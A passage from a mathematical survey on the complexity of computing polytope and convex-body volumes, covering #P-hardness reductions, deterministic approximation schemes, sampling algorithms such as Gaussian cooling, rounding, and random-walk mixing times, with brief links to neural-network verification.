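One remedy is to add the same large number M to every weight, where M exceeds the target t and the sum of all the weights. A set of k weights that added up to t now adds up to t + kM, and no set of any other size has that sum. All the contributions for the target t + kM therefore have the same sign, so the result is, up to sign, the number of sets of size k that originally added up to t. Repeating this for every k and adding the absolute values gives the full count. With M = 7, the weights 1, 2 and 3 become 8, 9 and 10. The target 10 gives −1, for the set {10}, and the target 17 gives +1, for {8, 9}. The other sizes give 0, so the count is 2.

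The whole procedure uses about 2n² volumes, so computing the volume of a cut cube is #P-hard.

This hardness result applies even to the simplest possible network, which has no hidden neurons and a single output a·x. If the inputs range over the unit box and the output must not exceed b, the violation rate is one minus the volume above, so computing it exactly is #P-hard. We can easily check whether this network has any violation by setting every input to 1 and comparing the output with b, but hidden layers make that check hard too.

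This hardness depends on large weights. If the weights are integers no larger than some fixed power of n, a(S) has few possible values, so a program can count how many even-sized and odd-sized sets reach each value without listing all 2ⁿ sets. For example, a thousand inputs with weights from 1 to 127 produce at most 127,001 different sums.

### Hardness with small coefficients

With more inequalities, small coefficients no longer make exact volume easy to compute. *Deterministic Volume Estimation of Truncated Hypercubes* (Gunluk, 2026) credits Dyer and Frieze with proving that exact volume is hard to compute both for the cube cut by one half-space and for polytopes whose inequalities have a totally unimodular coefficient matrix. Every square submatrix of such a matrix has determinant 0, 1 or −1, so every coefficient is also 0, 1 or −1.

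Order polytopes are an example. The possible orderings of n coordinates divide the cube into n! simplices of equal volume. An inequality such as x₁ ≤ x₃ keeps only the simplices whose ordering agrees with it. The volume is therefore 1/n! times the number of orderings that satisfy all the inequalities, called linear extensions. For x₁ ≤ x₃, x₂ ≤ x₃ and x₂ ≤ x₄, five of the 24 orderings qualify, so the volume is 5/24. Graham Brightwell and Peter Winkler proved in 1990 that counting linear extensions is #P-hard.

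An order polytope can also be a linear region. Three neurons that compute ReLU(x₃ − x₁), ReLU(x₃ − x₂) and ReLU(x₄ − x₂) are all active exactly in the interior of the polytope with volume 5/24. Computing the volume of one linear region is therefore #P-hard even for a single hidden layer whose weights are all 0, 1 or −1.

### A hard polytope with few vertices

The V-polytope version of the cut cube is a cross-polytope with one extra vertex, a point a with non-negative integer coordinates. Khachiyan (1989), in *The problem of calculating the volume of a polyhedron is enumerably hard*, proved that computing this polytope's volume is #P-hard. Ando and Kijima (2016), in *An FPTAS for the Volume of a V-polytope*, describe the proof as a reduction from counting the ways to split a list of integers into two parts with equal sums.

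A reduction of this kind is short. The cross-polytope has one facet for each choice of signs s = (±1, …, ±1), on the hyperplane s·x = 1. If s·a > 1, the point a lies beyond that facet, and joining the two adds a pyramid with volume (s·a − 1)/n!. The whole polytope therefore has volume

(2ⁿ + Σ_s (s·a − 1)₊)/n!.

A choice of signs s with s·a = 0 splits the coordinates of a into two parts with equal sums. Let N be the number of sign choices with s·a > 0, and let A be the sum of s·a over them. The sum in the formula is 2A − N if 2a replaces a as the extra vertex, and 3A − N if 3a does. These two volumes determine N. By symmetry, s·a is negative for another N sign choices, so it is zero for the remaining 2ⁿ − 2N.

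For a = (1, 2, 3), the volume is 29/6 with 2a and 41/6 with 3a. The corresponding sums are 21 and 33, so N = 2·33 − 3·21 = 3. This leaves 8 − 6 = 2 sign choices, both of which split {1, 2, 3} into {1, 2} and {3}. Every term in the sum is non-negative, so this reduction does not have to handle cancellation.

### Answers too long to write down

Dyer and Frieze asked whether the volume of an H-polytope with rational coefficients, written as a fraction, always has a length polynomial in the length of the input. Lawrence proved that it does not. The proof applies the map x → x/(1 + u·x) to the unit cube, with u = (1/2, 1/4, …, 1/2ⁿ). The result is a polytope with only 2n inequalities and short coefficients. Its volume is

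(2^((n² + 3n)/2)/n!) · Σ ±1/N,

where N runs over the integers from 2ⁿ to 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1, and the sign is plus if N has an odd number of ones in binary. A prime in that range divides only one of these N, so nothing can cancel it, and it must divide the denominator of the volume.

For n = 2, the sum is 1/4 − 1/5 − 1/6 + 1/7 and the volume is 44/105, whose denominator is divisible by 5 and 7, the primes in the range. For n = 20, the range contains 73,586 primes, each greater than a million, and all of them divide the denominator. The denominator therefore has more than 440,000 digits, although the polytope is defined by only 40 inequalities.

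Some polytopes have exact volumes too long for any polynomial-time algorithm to write out, however hard #P-hard problems turn out to be. The volume of the unit cube cut by a₁x₁ + ⋯ + aₙxₙ ≤ b can be written as a short fraction when the weights aᵢ and b are integers, because its denominator divides n!·a₁⋯aₙ, but it is still #P-hard to compute.

### Approximation without randomness

Neither #P-hardness nor the length of exact answers rules out a good approximation. Convex bodies have a fully polynomial-time randomized approximation scheme (FPRAS), based on random sampling. The deterministic counterpart, an FPTAS, has no chance of failure. Guo and N (2024) know of no lower bound that would exclude an FPTAS for polytopes given by their facets (*Deterministic Approximation for the Volume of the Truncated Fractional Matching Polytope*). The oracle bounds do not apply to these polytopes, because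 an algorithm that can read the inequalities is not limited to membership queries.

Many computer scientists expect an FPTAS for polytope volume to exist. *Computing the Volume of a Restricted Independent Set Polytope Deterministically* (Gamarnik and Smedira, 2023) cites the widespread belief that every problem with a polynomial-time randomized algorithm also has a deterministic one. Progress has been slow. *Deterministically Approximating the Volume of a Kostka Polytope* (Narayanan and Srivastava, 2025) reports that the best deterministic guarantee for general polytopes is still a factor of exp(O(n log n)), which is no better than a deterministic algorithm can achieve with only a membership oracle.

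Special classes of polytopes have better algorithms. The cut cube, or knapsack polytope, has an FPTAS by Ando and Kijima that takes about n³/ε steps. It finds the distribution of a·x for random x by adding one input at a time, and stores an approximation to each intermediate distribution so that the work does not double with each input. The scheme can estimate a violating volume directly, because replacing each xᵢ by 1 − xᵢ turns the violating part into another knapsack polytope. Subtracting an estimate of the safe part from 1 would not work for rare violations, because if the violating volume is one in a million, a 1% error in the safe part is 10,000 times as large.

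Ando and Kijima's 2016 scheme for Khachiyan's polytope is more delicate because it requires subtraction. It fills the polytope with an infinite sequence of cross-polytopes that shrink towards the extra vertex. The volume of their union depends only on the overlap between the first two. Slower shrinking fills the polytope better but makes the overlap nearly as large as the cross-polytope, so the subtraction loses more accuracy. Balancing the two effects gives a running time of order n¹⁰/ε⁶. Computing the overlap of two cross-polytopes exactly is also #P-hard.

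### Polytopes from graphs and matrices

Other results concern the relaxed independence polytope, which is built from a graph. It has a variable between 0 and 1 for each vertex and requires x_u + x_v ≤ 1 whenever an edge joins u and v. Capping every variable at 1/2 makes the polytope a cube, because the edge inequalities then hold automatically. Gamarnik and Smedira raised this cap slightly. For graphs with at most three edges at each vertex, their method works for caps up to about 0.512 and runs in quasi-polynomial time, where the exponent grows with the logarithm of the input size. *Approximating the volume of a truncated relaxation of the independence polytope* (Bencs and Regts, 2024) reduces the running time to polynomial for graphs with a bounded number of edges at each vertex. It also widens the margin above 1/2 from order 1/Δ² to order 1/Δ, where Δ is the largest number of edges at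 any vertex.

Guo and N treat the fractional matching polytope, which has a variable for each edge and requires the variables at each vertex to add up to at most 1. Capping every variable at 1/Δ, where Δ is the maximum degree, makes these inequalities redundant. Their FPTAS allows a slightly higher cap of (1 + δ)/Δ. It starts with the volume of the capped cube and corrects it with a series over groups of neighbouring vertices whose inequalities are violated together. Their convergence proof requires such violations to be rare and covers δ up to 1/(e⁴Δ). For Δ = 3, this raises the cap from 0.3333 to 0.3354. They consider current deterministic methods unable to handle these polytopes when the cap is loose or absent.

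Narayanan and Srivastava study Kostka polytopes, whose volumes help give the probability that a random matrix with fixed eigenvalues has a particular diagonal. The points of a Kostka polytope are triangular arrays of numbers with n rows, so its dimension is of order n². When the top row consists of distinct integers of moderate size, their algorithm approximates the volume within a factor of exp(O(n log n)). This factor is much smaller than exponential in the dimension, so the algorithm can estimate the logarithm of the volume with a relative error that shrinks as n grows. The algorithm is not an FPTAS, because the factor still grows with n.

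### Gunluk's lattice-counting method

In May 2026, Gunluk found an FPTAS for the volume of a cube cut by any fixed number of constraints that each put an upper limit on a sum f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ), where the functions fⱼ are non-negative, non-decreasing and convex. Such constraints include linear inequalities with non-negative coefficients and balls centred at a corner of the cube. *A Deterministic Algorithm of Quasi-Polynomial Complexity for Clipped Cubes Volume Approximation* (2024) had already handled cubes cut by one or two balls, or by a ball and a half-space, but more slowly.

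The method replaces volume by a count of lattice points, which are points with integer coordinates.

1. Enlarge the body by a factor u, which multiplies its volume by uⁿ.
2. Count the lattice points in the enlarged body approximately.
3. Divide the count by uⁿ.

Each lattice point stands for the unit cube with that point as its lowest corner. Rounding the coordinates of a point in the body down to integers cannot increase any fⱼ, so the rounded point still satisfies every constraint. The cubes therefore cover the enlarged body and stick out only near its boundary. Enlarging the body by a factor u of at least 9n^2.5/(εℓ) makes the excess small enough, where ℓ is the shortest distance from the origin to the edge of the original body along any axis.

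For a single half-space in ten dimensions with ε = 0.1 and no weight above b, Gunluk's rule gives u = 32,768, or 2¹⁵. The enlarged cube contains 2¹⁵⁰ lattice points, far too many to list. Writing each coordinate as 15 binary digits turns the problem into a knapsack count, the number of ways to choose from 150 weighted items without exceeding a weight limit. An earlier deterministic algorithm by Štefankovič, Vempala and Vigoda approximates this number in polynomial time.

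With a single half-space, the coefficients may have either sign, because replacing xⱼ by 1 − xⱼ reverses the sign of aⱼ. With several half-spaces, a replacement that makes a coefficient positive in one inequality can make one negative in another, and rounding down can move a point out of the body when some coefficients are negative.

Gunluk also shows that no better counting method would remove this restriction. The proof uses the points with coordinates 0 or 1 that satisfy −1 ≤ 2s·x ≤ 1, where s is a list of positive and negative integers. Since s·x is an integer, it must be zero. The origin is always a solution, and any other solution picks out a non-empty set of the integers that sums to zero. Deciding whether such a set exists is NP-hard, so a fast algorithm that reliably told a count of one from a count of two or more would quickly solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check.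 This rules out fast, accurate lattice counts for general coefficients, but it does not show that the volume is hard to approximate.

For k constraints, the method's running time grows as n to a power of order k², so it is practical only for very small k. A linear region of the ACAS Xu network can have hundreds of constraints, generally with coefficients of both signs.

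## Estimating volume by sampling, from Dyer, Frieze and Kannan to Gaussian cooling

The oracle bounds do not apply to randomized algorithms, which can estimate the volume of any convex body in polynomial time. Sampling uniformly from a box around the body does not achieve this, because the body may fill only a tiny fraction of the box.

It fails even for a ball. In even dimension n, a ball fills a fraction π^(n/2)/(2ⁿ·(n/2)!) of the smallest cube around it. The table shows this fraction and the number of samples the Chernoff bound gives for an error of at most 10% at 99% confidence.

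| Dimension | Ball's share of the cube | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 2,000 |
| 10 | 0.25% | 640,000 |
| 20 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 65 billion |
| 100 | 2 × 10⁻⁷⁰ | about 10⁷³ |

A rounder container does not help in general. In 100 dimensions, a cube fills only 5 × 10⁻³¹ of the volume of the smallest ball that contains it.

### A chain of nested bodies

In *A Random Polynomial Time Algorithm for Approximating the Volume of Convex Bodies* (1989), Martin Dyer, Alan Frieze and Ravi Kannan replaced the single tiny share with a product of many moderate ones. *Gaussian Cooling and O∗(n³) Algorithms for Volume and Gaussian Volume* (Cousins and Vempala, 2016) describes the construction's four steps for a convex body K.

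1. Change coordinates so that K contains the unit ball B and lies inside a ball of radius R with the same centre.
2. Form the bodies Kᵢ = K ∩ 2^(i/n)B. The smallest, K₀, is the unit ball, and the chain ends at K_m = K, when the growing ball covers K.
3. For each i from 1 to m, draw nearly uniform random points from Kᵢ and record the share q̂ᵢ that lies in Kᵢ₋₁.
4. Return vol(B)/(q̂₁q̂₂⋯q̂_m), corrected for the change of coordinates.

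Each true share qᵢ is at least one half. Shrinking Kᵢ towards the centre by a factor of 2^(1/n) halves its volume. The shrunken copy stays inside K, because K is convex and contains the centre, and it also fits in the smaller ball. It therefore lies in Kᵢ₋₁, so Kᵢ₋₁ has at least half the volume of Kᵢ.

The chain needs m = n log₂ R phases, rounded up. For the cube [−1, 1]¹⁰⁰ the outer radius is 10, so 333 phases are enough. The cube has about 5 × 10⁶⁹ times the volume of the ball inside it, and this ratio is the product of 333 factors, each at most 2. For a general body, the ellipsoid method, a standard optimization technique, achieves R = n^1.5, which means 997 phases in 100 dimensions.

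Drawing the random points is the hard part, since Kᵢ may fill a negligible share of any simple shape around it. Dyer, Frieze and Kannan used a random walk inside the body. The chain of bodies helps here as well, because a uniform random point of Kᵢ₋₁ has density at most twice the target density on Kᵢ, which makes it a good starting point, or warm start, for the walk in Kᵢ.

Lovász and Simonovits (1990), in *The Mixing Rate of Markov Chains, an Isoperimetric Inequality*, give a version that uses one walk for the whole chain of bodies. The walk starts at a random point of the inner ball, rounded to the nearest grid point. At each step the algorithm tosses a coin and either stays or picks a random neighbouring grid point, moving there only if it lies in the current body. After a fixed number of steps, the algorithm lets the walk enter the next body. Each run yields one nearly uniform point from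 every body, and the algorithm repeats the run until it has enough samples.

### How the errors combine

Lovász and Simonovits separate three sources of error: the grid only approximates the body, the walk's endpoint is only nearly uniform, and a finite sample gives only an estimate of each share. A finer grid controls the first error and longer walks control the second, so the sampling error determines how many points the algorithm needs.

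Suppose each phase uses k independent points. The estimate q̂ᵢ then has variance qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)/k. Dividing by qᵢ² gives the relative variance, (1 − qᵢ)/(kqᵢ), which is at most 1/k because qᵢ ≥ 1/2. For a product of m independent estimates, the relative variance is at most

(1 + 1/k)ᵐ − 1 ≈ m/k.

By Chebyshev's inequality, the relative error of the product exceeds ε with probability at most about m/(kε²). Setting k = 4m/ε² makes this bound 1/4 and requires 4m²/ε² samples in total. For the 100-dimensional cube and an error of 10%, that is about 133,000 samples per phase and 44 million in all, compared with 10⁷³ samples for the ball in its box.

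A more cautious calculation would require every share to be accurate to within ε/m, so that the errors could not add up to more than ε even if they were all in the same direction. This would take roughly m times as many samples. Dyer and Frieze sped up the algorithm by using the fact that independent errors partly cancel.

To raise the confidence, the algorithm can repeat the whole computation and return the median. The median is wrong only if at least half the runs are wrong. If each run succeeds with probability 3/4, 19 runs bring the chance of failure below 1%.

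The chain's length depends only on the dimension and on R, not on the polytope's share of the original input region. The volume of a violating polytope that fills one part in 10⁷⁰ of the region is therefore no harder to estimate than that of a large one of the same shape, provided the algorithm is given a ball inside it. For an H-polytope, linear programming finds the largest such ball. Because K must be convex, the method handles one linear region at a time.

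### From n²³ to n⁵

The running time is the number of phases times the number of samples per phase times the number of walk steps per sample. In the original algorithm, the walk was extremely slow. Corners of the body slowed it down, so Dyer, Frieze and Kannan approximated the body with a smooth one. Lovász and Simonovits (1993) report in *Random Walks in a Convex Body and an Improved Volume Algorithm* that, with this approximation, the algorithm required solving about n²³ convex optimization problems, or making n²⁷ membership queries. Like the other bounds in this history, these omit logarithmic factors and the dependence on ε.

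Several changes reduced the exponent in the next few years:

- Lovász and Simonovits proved in 1990 that a convex body has no severe bottleneck even if it has corners. This made the smoothing unnecessary and gave n¹⁶ membership queries. They wrote that they could not reach anything remotely practical.
- Applegate and Kannan reached n¹⁰ by integrating a smooth function that approximates the body, where earlier algorithms had used the body's sharp edge. They also sandwiched the body between two cubes whose sizes differ by a factor of order n, down from n^1.5. The square of that factor enters the running time.
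- Lovász independently reached n¹⁰ with the ball walk, which moves to a random point in a small ball around the current position and so does without the grid.
- Dyer and Frieze's treatment of independent errors lowered the exponent to 8.
- The 1993 algorithm of Lovász and Simonovits needed n⁷ queries. It requires only two thirds of the body to lie in the outer ball, so a few long spikes no longer force the outer radius up.

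In 1997, Kannan, Lovász and Simonovits gave an algorithm that takes about n⁵ steps in dimension n. It grows the body through about n stages and draws about n points at each stage. It uses these points both to estimate the ratio between the volumes of successive bodies and to find coordinates in which the next body is not too elongated. Each point takes about n³ steps, so the total is about n · n · n³ = n⁵.

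### Annealing

Every earlier algorithm used at least about n² random points. *Simulated Annealing in Convex Bodies and an O∗(n⁴) Volume Algorithm* (Lovász and Vempala, 2003; journal version 2006) reduced this to about n by replacing the chain of bodies with a chain of probability densities on a single body. The early densities fall off exponentially and concentrate near one point, and later ones become flatter until the last is nearly uniform. The technique is named after simulated annealing, an optimization method that imitates the slow cooling of metal.

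Let fᵢ be the function that defines the i-th density before normalization, and let Zᵢ be its integral over K. If X is a random point from that density, then

E[fᵢ₊₁(X)/fᵢ(X)] = ∫ (fᵢ₊₁/fᵢ) · (fᵢ/Zᵢ) dx = Zᵢ₊₁/Zᵢ.

The algorithm therefore estimates each ratio of integrals by averaging fᵢ₊₁/fᵢ over its sample. The first integral, Z₀, is easy to compute because almost all of its weight lies well inside the body. The last integral is the volume, which the algorithm estimates, as before, by multiplying Z₀ by the estimated ratios.

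Averages of this kind allow much larger jumps than counting does. For example, if fᵢ(x) = exp(−a|x|) on all of 100-dimensional space, dividing a by 1 + 1/√n = 1.1 multiplies the integral by 1.1¹⁰⁰, or nearly 14,000. If two nested bodies differed that much in volume, only one sample in 14,000 would land in the smaller one, and the relative variance of a single sample would be about 14,000. For the exponential densities, the relative variance is only 1.7, because in high dimensions almost all sampled points lie at nearly the same distance from the centre and the ratio fᵢ₊₁/fᵢ takes similar values at most of them.

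With a factor of 1 + 1/√n per phase, about √n phases cover the whole range. The relative variances add up as they did for nested bodies, so about √n samples per phase are enough, or about n samples in total. Each sample takes n³ steps, so the algorithm takes about n⁴ steps.

### Gaussian cooling

Cousins and Vempala removed another factor of n for well-rounded bodies. A body is well-rounded if it contains the unit ball and the average squared distance of its points from the centre is at most of order n. For example, the cube [−1, 1]ⁿ is well-rounded because it contains the unit ball and its average squared distance is n/3.

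Their densities are Gaussians restricted to K, proportional to exp(−|x|²/(2σ²)). The initial variance is σ² = 1/(4n), so a typical point lies at distance 1/2 from the centre, inside the unit ball. If K lies in a ball of radius C√n, the schedule is as follows:

- While σ² is at most 1, multiply it by 1 + 1/n in each phase.
- Once σ² is above 1, multiply it by 1 + σ²/(2C²n).
- When σ² would exceed C²n, jump directly to the uniform distribution.

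The steps can grow because K is bounded, which limits how much the density can change. On K, the exponent |x|²/(2σ²) is at most C²n/(2σ²). Multiplying σ² by 1 + α lowers the exponent by at most α times that bound, which is 1/4 when α = σ²/(2C²n). Consecutive functions therefore differ by a factor of at most e^(1/4) ≈ 1.28 on K, so a sample from one phase is always a warm start for the next.

The errors stay small too. For a Gaussian of variance σ² restricted to K, the variance of |X|² is at most 4σ² times its mean, and so at most 4σ²C²n. The relative variance of one evaluated ratio is close to (α/(2σ²))² times this bound, or σ²/(4C²n). Doubling σ² takes roughly C²n/σ² phases, so the relative variances over one doubling add up to a constant. There are about log n doublings, so the number of samples per phase only has to grow with log n.

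A sample at variance σ² takes about σ²n² steps of the ball walk. As σ² rises, each sample takes more steps, but the number of phases per doubling of σ² falls in proportion. If σ² instead grew by a fixed factor of 1 + 1/n per phase, the last doublings would each take about n phases with n³ steps per sample, and the total would return to n⁴. The table compares step counts, omitting logarithmic factors and the dependence on ε.

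| Algorithm | Phases | Samples per phase | Steps per sample | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kannan, Lovász and Simonovits | n | n | n³ | n⁵ |
| Lovász and Vempala | √n | √n | n³ | n⁴ |
| Gaussian cooling, σ² up to 1 | n | 1 | n² | n³ |
| Gaussian cooling, each later doubling of σ² | n/σ² | 1 | σ²n² | n³ |

For the cube [−1, 1]¹⁰⁰, the constant C is 1. The schedule takes about 600 phases to raise σ² from 1/400 to 1 and about 200 more to reach 100. Doubling σ² from 50 to 100 takes three phases, compared with 70 at the fixed rate. The total of about 800 phases is more than the 333 nested bodies, but the relative variances now add up to less than 10/k, compared with a bound of 333/k for the nested bodies. About 3 million independent samples would give 10% accuracy with probability 3/4, down from 44 million.

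The published algorithm is far more conservative. It uses 512·log(C²n)/ε² samples per phase, and the number of steps per sample includes a constant of 10¹⁶. The theorem describes how the amount of computation grows with n, but it gives little indication of how long a program would take.

If the process stops at σ² = 1, it gives the integral of a standard Gaussian over K, the probability that a standard normal input lies in K. The n³ bound for this quantity holds for every convex set that contains the unit ball, however elongated.

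Kook and Vempala (2026) study how much faster the cooling can go in *Thin-Shell Stability of Gaussian Cooling*. Raising σ² by a factor 1 + α shifts the average of |X|² by about α·Var(|X|²)/(2σ²). The next density overlaps well with the current one only if this shift is no larger than the spread of |X|², so α can be of order σ²/√Var(|X|²). They prove that for a body in isotropic position, the variance stays near order n throughout the cooling. The algorithm can therefore use α of order σ²/√n and find a first random point in about n^2.5 queries, compared with n³ for the schedule above. This speeds up sampling but does not improve the n³ bound for volume.

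### Rounding

Gaussian cooling is slow on elongated bodies. If the average squared distance from the centre is R², the bound on the number of steps is of order max(R²n², n³)/ε². Stretching one side of the 100-dimensional cube by a factor of 1,000 multiplies R² by about 10,000 and raises the numerator of the bound from n³ = 10⁶ to about 3 × 10⁹. A linear region squeezed between two nearly parallel hyperplanes has the same problem.

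Rescaling one axis fixes the stretched cube. For a general body, the long directions are unknown, and an algorithm must find and rescale them before it can estimate the volume efficiently. This step is called rounding. It usually aims for near-isotropic position, in which a random point from the body has mean close to zero and variance close to 1 in every direction. If the coordinate change has linear part T, the algorithm divides the final volume estimate by |det T|.

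Rounding a body requires sampling from it while it is still hard to sample. About n random points would reveal the long directions, but a walk in an elongated body takes many steps to produce each point. Lovász and Vempala gave a separate rounding procedure that takes on the order of n⁴ steps, so after Gaussian cooling, rounding took longer than the volume estimate itself.

Jia, Laddha and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing Isotropy and Volume to KLS*, round the body gradually. They intersect it with a small ball, round the intersection, enlarge the ball and repeat. At each ball size, they first draw a few samples, just enough to tell the long directions from the short ones, and stretch the short ones by a factor of two. These first samples take a lot of computation, but stretching enlarges the ball that fits inside the body, so the next samples take less. This saving offsets the work of drawing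 more samples for a finer estimate.

Together with Gaussian cooling, this gives a volume algorithm for every convex body with

Õ(n^3.5/ψ² + n³/ε²)

membership queries, where Õ hides logarithmic factors. The number ψ describes the worst bottleneck of any body in isotropic position: the smallest possible area of a cut, divided by the share of the volume on its smaller side. (Jia and colleagues use the letter ψ for the reciprocal.) The KLS conjecture states that ψ is at least a positive constant in every dimension, and *Presenting a proof of the Kannan-Lovász-Simonovits conjecture* (2026) proved it in October 2026. The bound is then Õ(n^3.5 + n³/ε²). Earlier work had already shown that 1/ψ grows at most logarithmically, so the proof improves only factors that Õ hides.

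The first term comes from rounding and does not depend on ε. If we ignore constants and logarithmic factors, it exceeds the second term only when ε is larger than n^(−1/4). For a 10% error (ε = 0.1), that happens above 10,000 dimensions.

The 2020 version of the paper stated a better bound for rounding, n³/ψ² in the notation used here. It doubled the radius of the ball in each round and relied on the larger intersection still being well-rounded. The later version enlarges the radius by a factor of only 1 + 1/√n, so it needs about √n times as many rounds, which accounts for the extra √n in its bound. Liu, Stepin and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Oracle Bounds for Isotropic Rounding*, show that this change was necessary. They construct a symmetric body whose intersection with an ellipsoid is isotropic, but whose intersection with the doubled ellipsoid has an average squared distance of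 order n², while well-roundedness allows only order n.

They also got around the obstacle with an algorithm that restricts a Gaussian to the body and doubles its variance in each phase, so it needs only logarithmically many phases. After a doubling, the distribution can be elongated, with a variance of up to about n² in some direction. The algorithm therefore samples with a particle that moves in straight lines and bounces off the walls. The number of queries this sampler needs grows with the square root of the largest variance, rather than with the variance itself, as it does for the ball walk. Rounding then takes Õ(n³) queries, and estimating the volume takes Õ(n³/ε²) for every convex body, with no separate n^3.5 term.

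Liu and colleagues prove that rounding takes at least about n³ queries. The best lower bound for volume, by Rademacher and Vempala, is only about n². Any volume algorithm substantially faster than n³ therefore cannot begin by putting the body into near-isotropic position. For a quantum computer that can query the oracle in superposition, *Improved Upper and Lower Bounds for Quantum Convex-Body Volume Estimation* (Zhang, 2026) gives an algorithm with Õ(n^2.5 + n^1.5/ε) queries and a lower bound of order n.

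### The price of precision

All these algorithms run in polynomial time for a fixed precision, but their running time grows as 1/ε², so each further decimal digit multiplies it by 100. Reducing the error from 10% to 0.1% takes 10,000 times as long, and matching the 16 digits of an ordinary floating-point number would take about 10³⁰ times as long.

An algorithm whose running time grew as a power of log(1/ε) would need only modest extra work for each further digit of accuracy. It would also compute some volumes exactly that are #P-hard to compute, such as that of the unit cube cut by a half-space with integer coefficients a₁, …, aₙ. That volume is a multiple of 1/(n!·a₁⋯aₙ), so an estimate with relative error below 1/(2·n!·a₁⋯aₙ) determines it exactly. With coefficients 1, 2 and 3, an error below 1/72 is enough, and random sampling reaches it easily. With 30 coefficients of about 1,000, the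 error must be below 2 × 10⁻¹²³. Then 1/ε² is more than 10²⁴⁵, while log(1/ε) is only about 283.

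## How fast the random walks mix

Volume algorithms based on sampling spend most of their time on random walks. The mixing time of a walk inside a body is the number of steps it needs before its position is nearly uniform. In dimension n = 100, reducing the mixing time from n³ steps to n² makes each random point about 100 times faster to produce.

### One step of each walk

From the current point x, the ball walk picks a uniform random point in the ball of fixed radius δ around x. It moves to that point if the point lies in the body and otherwise stays at x.

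Hit-and-run takes the line through the current point x in a uniform random direction and moves to a uniform random point on the chord, the part of that line inside the body. It has no radius to choose. Coordinate hit-and-run, also known as Gibbs sampling, uses only directions parallel to the axes.

For an H-polytope, each inequality limits how far the walk can move along the line. For example, in the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), the line through the current point (0.2, 0.3) with direction (1, 1) consists of the points (0.2 + λ, 0.3 + λ). The inequality x₁ ≥ 0 requires λ ≥ −0.2, x₂ ≥ 0 requires λ ≥ −0.3, and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 requires λ ≤ 0.25, so hit-and-run draws λ uniformly between −0.2 and 0.25. If the coordinate version picks the first axis, it keeps x₂ = 0.3 and draws x₁ uniformly between 0 and 0.7.

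With m inequalities in n variables, a hit-and-run step takes about mn arithmetic operations, because it multiplies the whole matrix A by the direction. A coordinate step uses only one column of A and takes about m operations.

In all three walks, a step from x to y is as likely as a step from y to x, so a uniformly distributed point stays uniformly distributed after any number of steps.

### Conductance and bottlenecks

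The usual measure of a walk's progress is the total variation distance between its distribution and the uniform distribution. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set. The mixing time for an error ε is the number of steps after which this distance is at most ε.

A random walk mixes slowly when the region it moves through has a bottleneck. *The Kannan-Lovász-Simonovits Conjecture* (Lee and Vempala, 2018) gives the example of a dumbbell, which has two large parts joined by a thin neck. A walk that starts in one part rarely enters the neck, so it takes a long time to reach the other part.

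Conductance makes this precise. For a set S with at most half the volume, take a uniform random point in S and compute the probability that the next step leaves S. The conductance φ is the smallest such probability over all sets S. If the starting density is at most M times the uniform density, the total variation distance after t steps is at most

√M · (1 − φ²/2)ᵗ.

The distance is therefore below ε after (2/φ²) · ln(√M/ε) steps. With φ = 0.01, M = 2 and ε = 0.01, that is about 99,000 steps.

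A walk with conductance φ always takes at least about 1/φ steps to mix, and it can take about 1/φ². For example, a walk with unit steps in a corridor of length L has conductance of order 1/L but needs about L² steps to cover the corridor, because steps in opposite directions cancel.

An isoperimetric inequality gives a lower bound on the area of any surface that divides a body in two. For the ball walk, this rules out small conductance, which would mean that the walk rarely crosses between some part of the body and the rest.

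1. Most points of S then have a low probability of leaving S, and most points outside have a low probability of entering it. These two groups are the cores.
2. Two points within a distance of about δ/√n have largely overlapping sets of possible next positions. A point in one core and a point in the other cannot overlap this much, so the cores are at least that far apart.
3. By the isoperimetric inequality, the layer between the cores has a volume of at least about ψ · δ/√n times that of the smaller core. Here ψ is the smallest ratio of a cut's area to the volume on its smaller side.
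4. Points in this layer cross with a fixed positive probability, so crossings cannot be rarer than the size of the layer allows.

The conductance is thus at least of order ψδ/√n. In isotropic position, a radius δ of order 1/√n keeps most of the balls inside the body. The conductance is then of order ψ/n and the mixing time is of order n²/ψ². Kannan, Lovász and Simonovits obtained this result in 1997.

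### Warm and cold starts

The volume algorithms give every walk a warm start, so M is a small constant. In a cold start, M is very large, or infinite if the walk begins at a single point.

The ball walk can be extremely slow from a cold start. From a corner of a 100-dimensional cube, a random step stays inside the cube only if all 100 coordinates change in the right direction, so only about one attempt in 2¹⁰⁰, or roughly 10³⁰, succeeds.

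Such corners fill only a tiny fraction of the cube, and a warm start rarely lands in one. If the slow regions make up a fraction s of the volume, an M-warm start lands in them with probability at most Ms. Keeping this probability below ε for a larger M requires a smaller step radius, which slows the walk everywhere. Kook and Vempala (2026), in *Spectral Gaps of Hit-and-Run and Coordinate Hit-and-Run*, note that the ball walk's mixing time must grow at least linearly with M.

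Hit-and-run takes short steps near a corner because the chords there are short, but chord length is proportional to the distance from the corner, so the steps grow as the walk moves away. Its mixing time grows only with ln M. For example, in 100 dimensions, a start spread evenly over a cube in the corner with a thousandth of the full side length has M = 10³⁰⁰, but ln M is only 691.

### Hit-and-run from 1999 to 2022

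In 1999 Lovász proved that hit-and-run mixes in about n²(R/r)² steps from a 2-warm start, where the body contains a ball of radius r and lies in a ball of radius R. The full bound has an extra factor of ε⁻² log(2/ε). In 2006 Lovász and Vempala improved the bound to n²(R/r)² log(M/ε) from an M-warm start, for any M, and proved that the walk mixes in polynomial time from any single interior point. No other walk had this guarantee for all convex bodies.

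A long cylinder shows that n²(R/r)² cannot be improved in general. Suppose its cross-section is a ball of radius 1 and its length is 2R. In high dimensions, almost every point of the cross-section is close to its edge, so a typical chord is about 1/√n long. A random direction has a component of about 1/√n along the axis, so each step moves the point only about 1/n along the cylinder. Because the steps are random, covering a distance R takes about (nR)² = n²R² of them.

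Isotropic bodies are not that elongated, but R/r is still typically about √n, so these bounds give n³ steps, compared with n²/ψ² for the ball walk. Chen and Eldan (2022) proved the first bound with n²/ψ² for hit-and-run in *Hit-and-run mixing via localization schemes*. Their proof gradually multiplies the uniform density by random Gaussian factors, which reduces the problem to sampling from a narrow Gaussian restricted to the body.

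But their bound has an additional factor of (M/ε)¹¹ log⁵(M/ε). With M = 2 and ε = 0.1, (M/ε)¹¹ alone is about 2 × 10¹⁴, which in any realistic dimension n is far more than the factor of n that the proof saves. They asked whether the dependence on M could be reduced to a power of log M.

### Zhang's balanced needles

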